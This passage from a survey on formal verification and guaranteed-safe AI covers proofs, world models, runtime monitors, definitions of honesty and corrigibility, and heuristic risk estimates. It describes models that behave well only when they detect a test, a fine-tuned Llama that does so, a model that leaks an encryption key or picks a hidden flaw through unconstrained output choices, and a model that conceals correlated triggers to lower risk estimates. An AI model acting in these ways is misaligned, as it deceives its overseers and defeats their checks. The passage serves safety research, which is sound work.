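3. If the store starts below 47, it therefore never reaches 50.

The proof only needs to set limits wide enough to include whatever really happens, rather than predict the temperature. Defenders of the approach call this a sound overapproximation. The limits can also be probabilities. As Martinez Suñe points out in reply to a critic, the approach does not depend on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero.

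But if a fire heats the store by 10 degrees a minute, the world model is false and the proof no longer guarantees safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a monitor that compares the real temperature with the model's prediction and switches to a cautious backup controller when the two differ. This works if the monitor detects the difference while the backup can still prevent the harm.

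### The DNA-synthesis objection

Critics argue that such proofs are out of reach for the threats that matter most. One of their examples is a proof that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make anything harmful.

The proof would need a definition of harm, and a sequence can do harm in many ways. It might encode a new virus, or someone might insert it directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool. The proof would also need a world model that covers the human body. The critics say the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do is to simulate it in a whole body over several years. They compare this with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A whole-body simulation would have to cover about 36 trillion cells and would need detailed measurements of their initial state.

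A buyer with a valid proof would still have to know that the proof describes the machine they have, because the manufacturer could have wired that machine differently or hidden a backdoor in it. Verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander had a similar limitation. The proof ruled out certain bugs in the code but did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the verifier can show that a virus cannot infect people by showing that it cannot enter a human cell, so it does not have to predict an illness. The verifier would pair every protein that the sequence encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model how each pair interacts within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. The sequence would pass if no pair let the virus in.

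This is a much smaller calculation than simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. The defenders therefore suggest allowing a risky sequence if scientists already have an antibody that neutralises it. They admit that the scheme is too hard for current technology. They propose cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to identify the machine.

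The reply makes the problem easier by replacing "harmless" with "cannot enter a human cell". But a virus can destroy wheat without entering a human cell, and a toxin can damage human cells from outside. Someone could also inject a sequence into cells that it could not enter on its own. The regulator could add a rule for each of these cases, but would then be relying on a list of possible harms, much as testers rely on a list of possible failures. Proof would still improve on testing in one respect, because it would cover every sequence for the harms on the list.

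A list of forbidden outcomes is also incomplete in another way, because a machine that never makes any DNA satisfies it perfectly. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore asks for two bounds:

required behaviour ⊆ what the system can do ⊆ permitted behaviour.

For the DNA machine, the first part might be a set of ordinary medical orders it must be able to fill. Gopinath notes that people and institutions still have to choose legitimate bounds.

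The defenders consider the approach better suited to electricity grids and supply chains than to chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. They also exclude AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles, since these might invalidate any world model. They do hope to contain AI that can manipulate people. A sceptic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology and, if the solution is to use such an AI only for tasks with formally verifiable answers, how much valuable work that leaves.

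ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has changed the aims of Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme of this kind. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the programme's first application.

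In cybersecurity, specifications are relatively easy to write and AI can now do much of the proving. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and their assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The programme therefore funds tools that help people examine a specification, for example by showing them edge cases it allows. Proof cannot settle which risks are acceptable, and the programme aims to include people affected by that choice.

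### Honesty and correction

An overseer would not need a separate rule for every virus and toxin if it could prove that the model is honest and accepts correction. Neither property has an agreed formal definition.

AISI lists the definition of honesty as an open problem and offers a first guess. Roughly, a model is honest if no small program can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. A model that gives accurate advice on medicines except when the question mentions its owner's products would fail this test, because a small program could predict its errors by looking for the product names.

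Taken literally, the test would also fail a model that does its best but makes mistakes on long multiplications, because a small program can recognise long numbers. A model could pass the test while giving wrong answers that only a large program could detect. AISI hopes that a good definition of honesty would be weaker than correctness, so that an overseer could get the model's real best guess even when no method could guarantee the right answer.

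Corrigibility is no easier to define. A model running a power grid might warn its operators that switching it off now would cut the supply to a hospital. The operators need the warning if it is true, but if the model arranged the situation to avoid being switched off, giving the warning is a form of resistance. A formal specification would have to distinguish these cases by what the model computes, and nobody knows what pattern in its weights to look for.

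### Three ways around a written specification

Christiano has suggested three ways to verify a model without writing down what good behaviour is. He considered none of them satisfactory alone, but they left him optimistic that verification could still be useful.

Developers could train a model to predict which outputs a human overseer would call catastrophic, and use it as the specification. They would then try to prove that the deployed model never produces such an output. The overseer model is needed only during verification, so it can be far slower than the deployed model, and developers can favour reliability over speed when designing it. But it is also a learned model and may be wrong about unusual outputs. A proof would carry those mistakes over to the deployed model.

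**Developers could build a stronger overseer from a trusted one.** Suppose developers trust a model of how a person answers simple questions. Many copies of it could work together on a harder question, a method known as amplification. Developers could then train a faster model to do the same work and verify it against the group. Copies of this new model could form the next group, and so on. This approach stalls at the first step because it needs a trusted model to start. Christiano hopes that a weak model that answers a narrow range of questions might be easier to verify, or that developers could start from a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules instead of a human.

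Proofs about a network often give the adversary extra power by allowing "attacks" that no real input could produce. Interval bounds do this when they treat connected neurons as if they could vary independently. If this stronger adversary still can't cause a failure, no real input can either. Christiano suggests extending an existing catastrophe detector to these impossible cases and searching for any it flags, which might avoid the need for a formal specification. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe in a situation that cannot occur, and developers would still need a detector that works on real cases. The result would also have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be an ordinary proof.

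### Models that behave alike in every test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows why a developer who avoids defining honesty, and specifies only how the model must behave in tests, would not establish whether the model is honest.

Suppose one model always refuses to design a dangerous virus, while another refuses only if it detects signs of a test. If every test contains such signs, both models produce the same distribution of results. As with the trigger hidden behind RSA-2048, a clean test record is therefore no evidence of which model the overseer has.

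Santos-Grueiro calls such models normatively indistinguishable. The theorem assumes that models can recognise something associated with evaluation and are flexible enough to act on it. Test results then narrow the possibilities to a set of models that comply under test conditions, but don't show which one the developer has.

To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, using ordinary supervised training. The model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly indicated an evaluation, but not reliably when the prompt indicated it indirectly. The experiment does not show how often models develop such behaviour by themselves.

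The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, since no test can separate two models that give the same results on every test. It is useful mainly because it shows what would have to change. Either the tests must contain no sign that they are tests, or the overseer needs evidence other than the model's behaviour, such as its internal workings.

### Choices that the specification leaves open

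A model can also cause harm while meeting a correct specification every time. Suppose a specification accepts 1,000 equally good versions of a program. The model's choice among them can carry about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000) that the certificate does not constrain. With 26 such programs, the model could leak a 256-bit encryption key by choosing which version of each to write.

A model could also use the freedom to pursue a hidden goal. If one of the 1,000 versions contains a flaw that the specification misses, a model that chooses at random will pick it 0.1% of the time, but a model with a hidden goal that the flaw serves can pick it every time and still have a valid certificate. Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*. They are particularly concerned about open-ended work such as research advice, where a model could give sound suggestions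 and consistently leave out the experiment that would expose a problem.

The most direct defence is to demand a proof that the answer is both correct and unique. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that the model can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Over 1,000 questions, that could still add up to 1,000 bits. This defence works for a greatest common divisor, which is unique, but most programming tasks have many valid solutions. A rule such as "give the first valid program in alphabetical order" would make the answer unique, but someone would have to prove that no earlier program is valid.

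Another defence is to accept only outputs whose hash, a short scrambled code computed from the text, begins with k zeros. An honest model needs about 2^k attempts to find one, or about 1,000 when k = 10. But a program with hundreds of lines may have thousands of free bits in its comments, spacing and variable names, and removing even 1,000 of them would take about 10^301 attempts. AISI adds that a model could keep the harmful part of its answer and reword the rest until the hash begins with enough zeros.

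Training could also reward the model for varying its answers, but a model can earn that reward by changing variable names while keeping the same security flaw in every version.

Pfau and Irving propose a game to encourage variation in things that matter:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, the model that does the work, produces an output.
3. If Bob's test does not flag the output, Alice wins.
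4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output of similar quality that the test does not flag.

If Alice has a habit that the task does not require, Bob can choose a test that flags it. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose evenly among all the high-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one of similar quality close to it, at least half of her outputs will then be good.

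Half is far too low for most purposes, and Pfau and Irving themselves call it a weak goal. They don't yet know how the game would work between models with limited computing power, and the two players might cooperate if they shared a hidden aim. A commenter objected that the game could push a well-behaved model towards harmful outputs for the sake of variety. The reply was that most of the features Bob could test for have nothing to do with harm, so the pressure would be weak. Pfau and Irving suggest an experiment in which developers train a model to write vulnerable code and then see whether the game makes the vulnerabilities rare again.

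### Heuristic arguments

Where a proof is impossible or too long, an overseer might accept a careful estimate. Suppose a network contains 10,000 small errors, each of which moves its output up or down by 0.001. Without more information about the errors, a proof has to allow for all of them moving the output in the same direction, for a total of 10. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical total is 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.1.

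A heuristic argument makes such assumptions explicit. A comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes the idea as treating some parts of a system as noise, or as independent of each other, given what is known about the rest. ARC hopes to develop heuristic arguments that a computer can check, even if they are too long for people to understand.

Certificates could be especially useful for rare disasters. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds once in a million cases. All three hold together once in 10^18 cases, so random testing would need about that many trials to see one catastrophe. If an overseer understands that the conditions are independent, it can estimate each one's probability separately from about three million samples and multiply the results.

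The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If the same trigger sets off all three, a catastrophe occurs once in a million cases, a trillion times more often than estimated. A new fact about the system can overturn a heuristic argument, though not a proof. This is a serious weakness if training rewards a model for a low estimate, because the model may learn to hide the connection between the conditions. ARC therefore wants estimates that remain accurate even when a model is trained to lower them.

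Progress so far has been on systems much simpler than current language models. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a network's internal workings were better than simple random sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. ARC then turned to the theory of small networks with random weights. Its work is guided by a conjecture called the matching sampling principle: whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the system's structure can do at least as well if it has the right information about that structure. ARC now has fairly general methods that compete with sampling on one family of mathematical problems, averages of random products. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that the method has to find.

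AISI's agenda includes a related conjecture, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If a version of this holds for computations and a network never misbehaves, there would be an explanation, and an overseer could ask for it. ARC's executive director, who returned to the organisation in 2026, planned to spend six months finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment, according to *Returning to ARC*.

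Even a weaker standard of evidence needs a specification. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, which requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or their effects on the world. The function could be far too slow to run in practice, but somebody would still have to define it.
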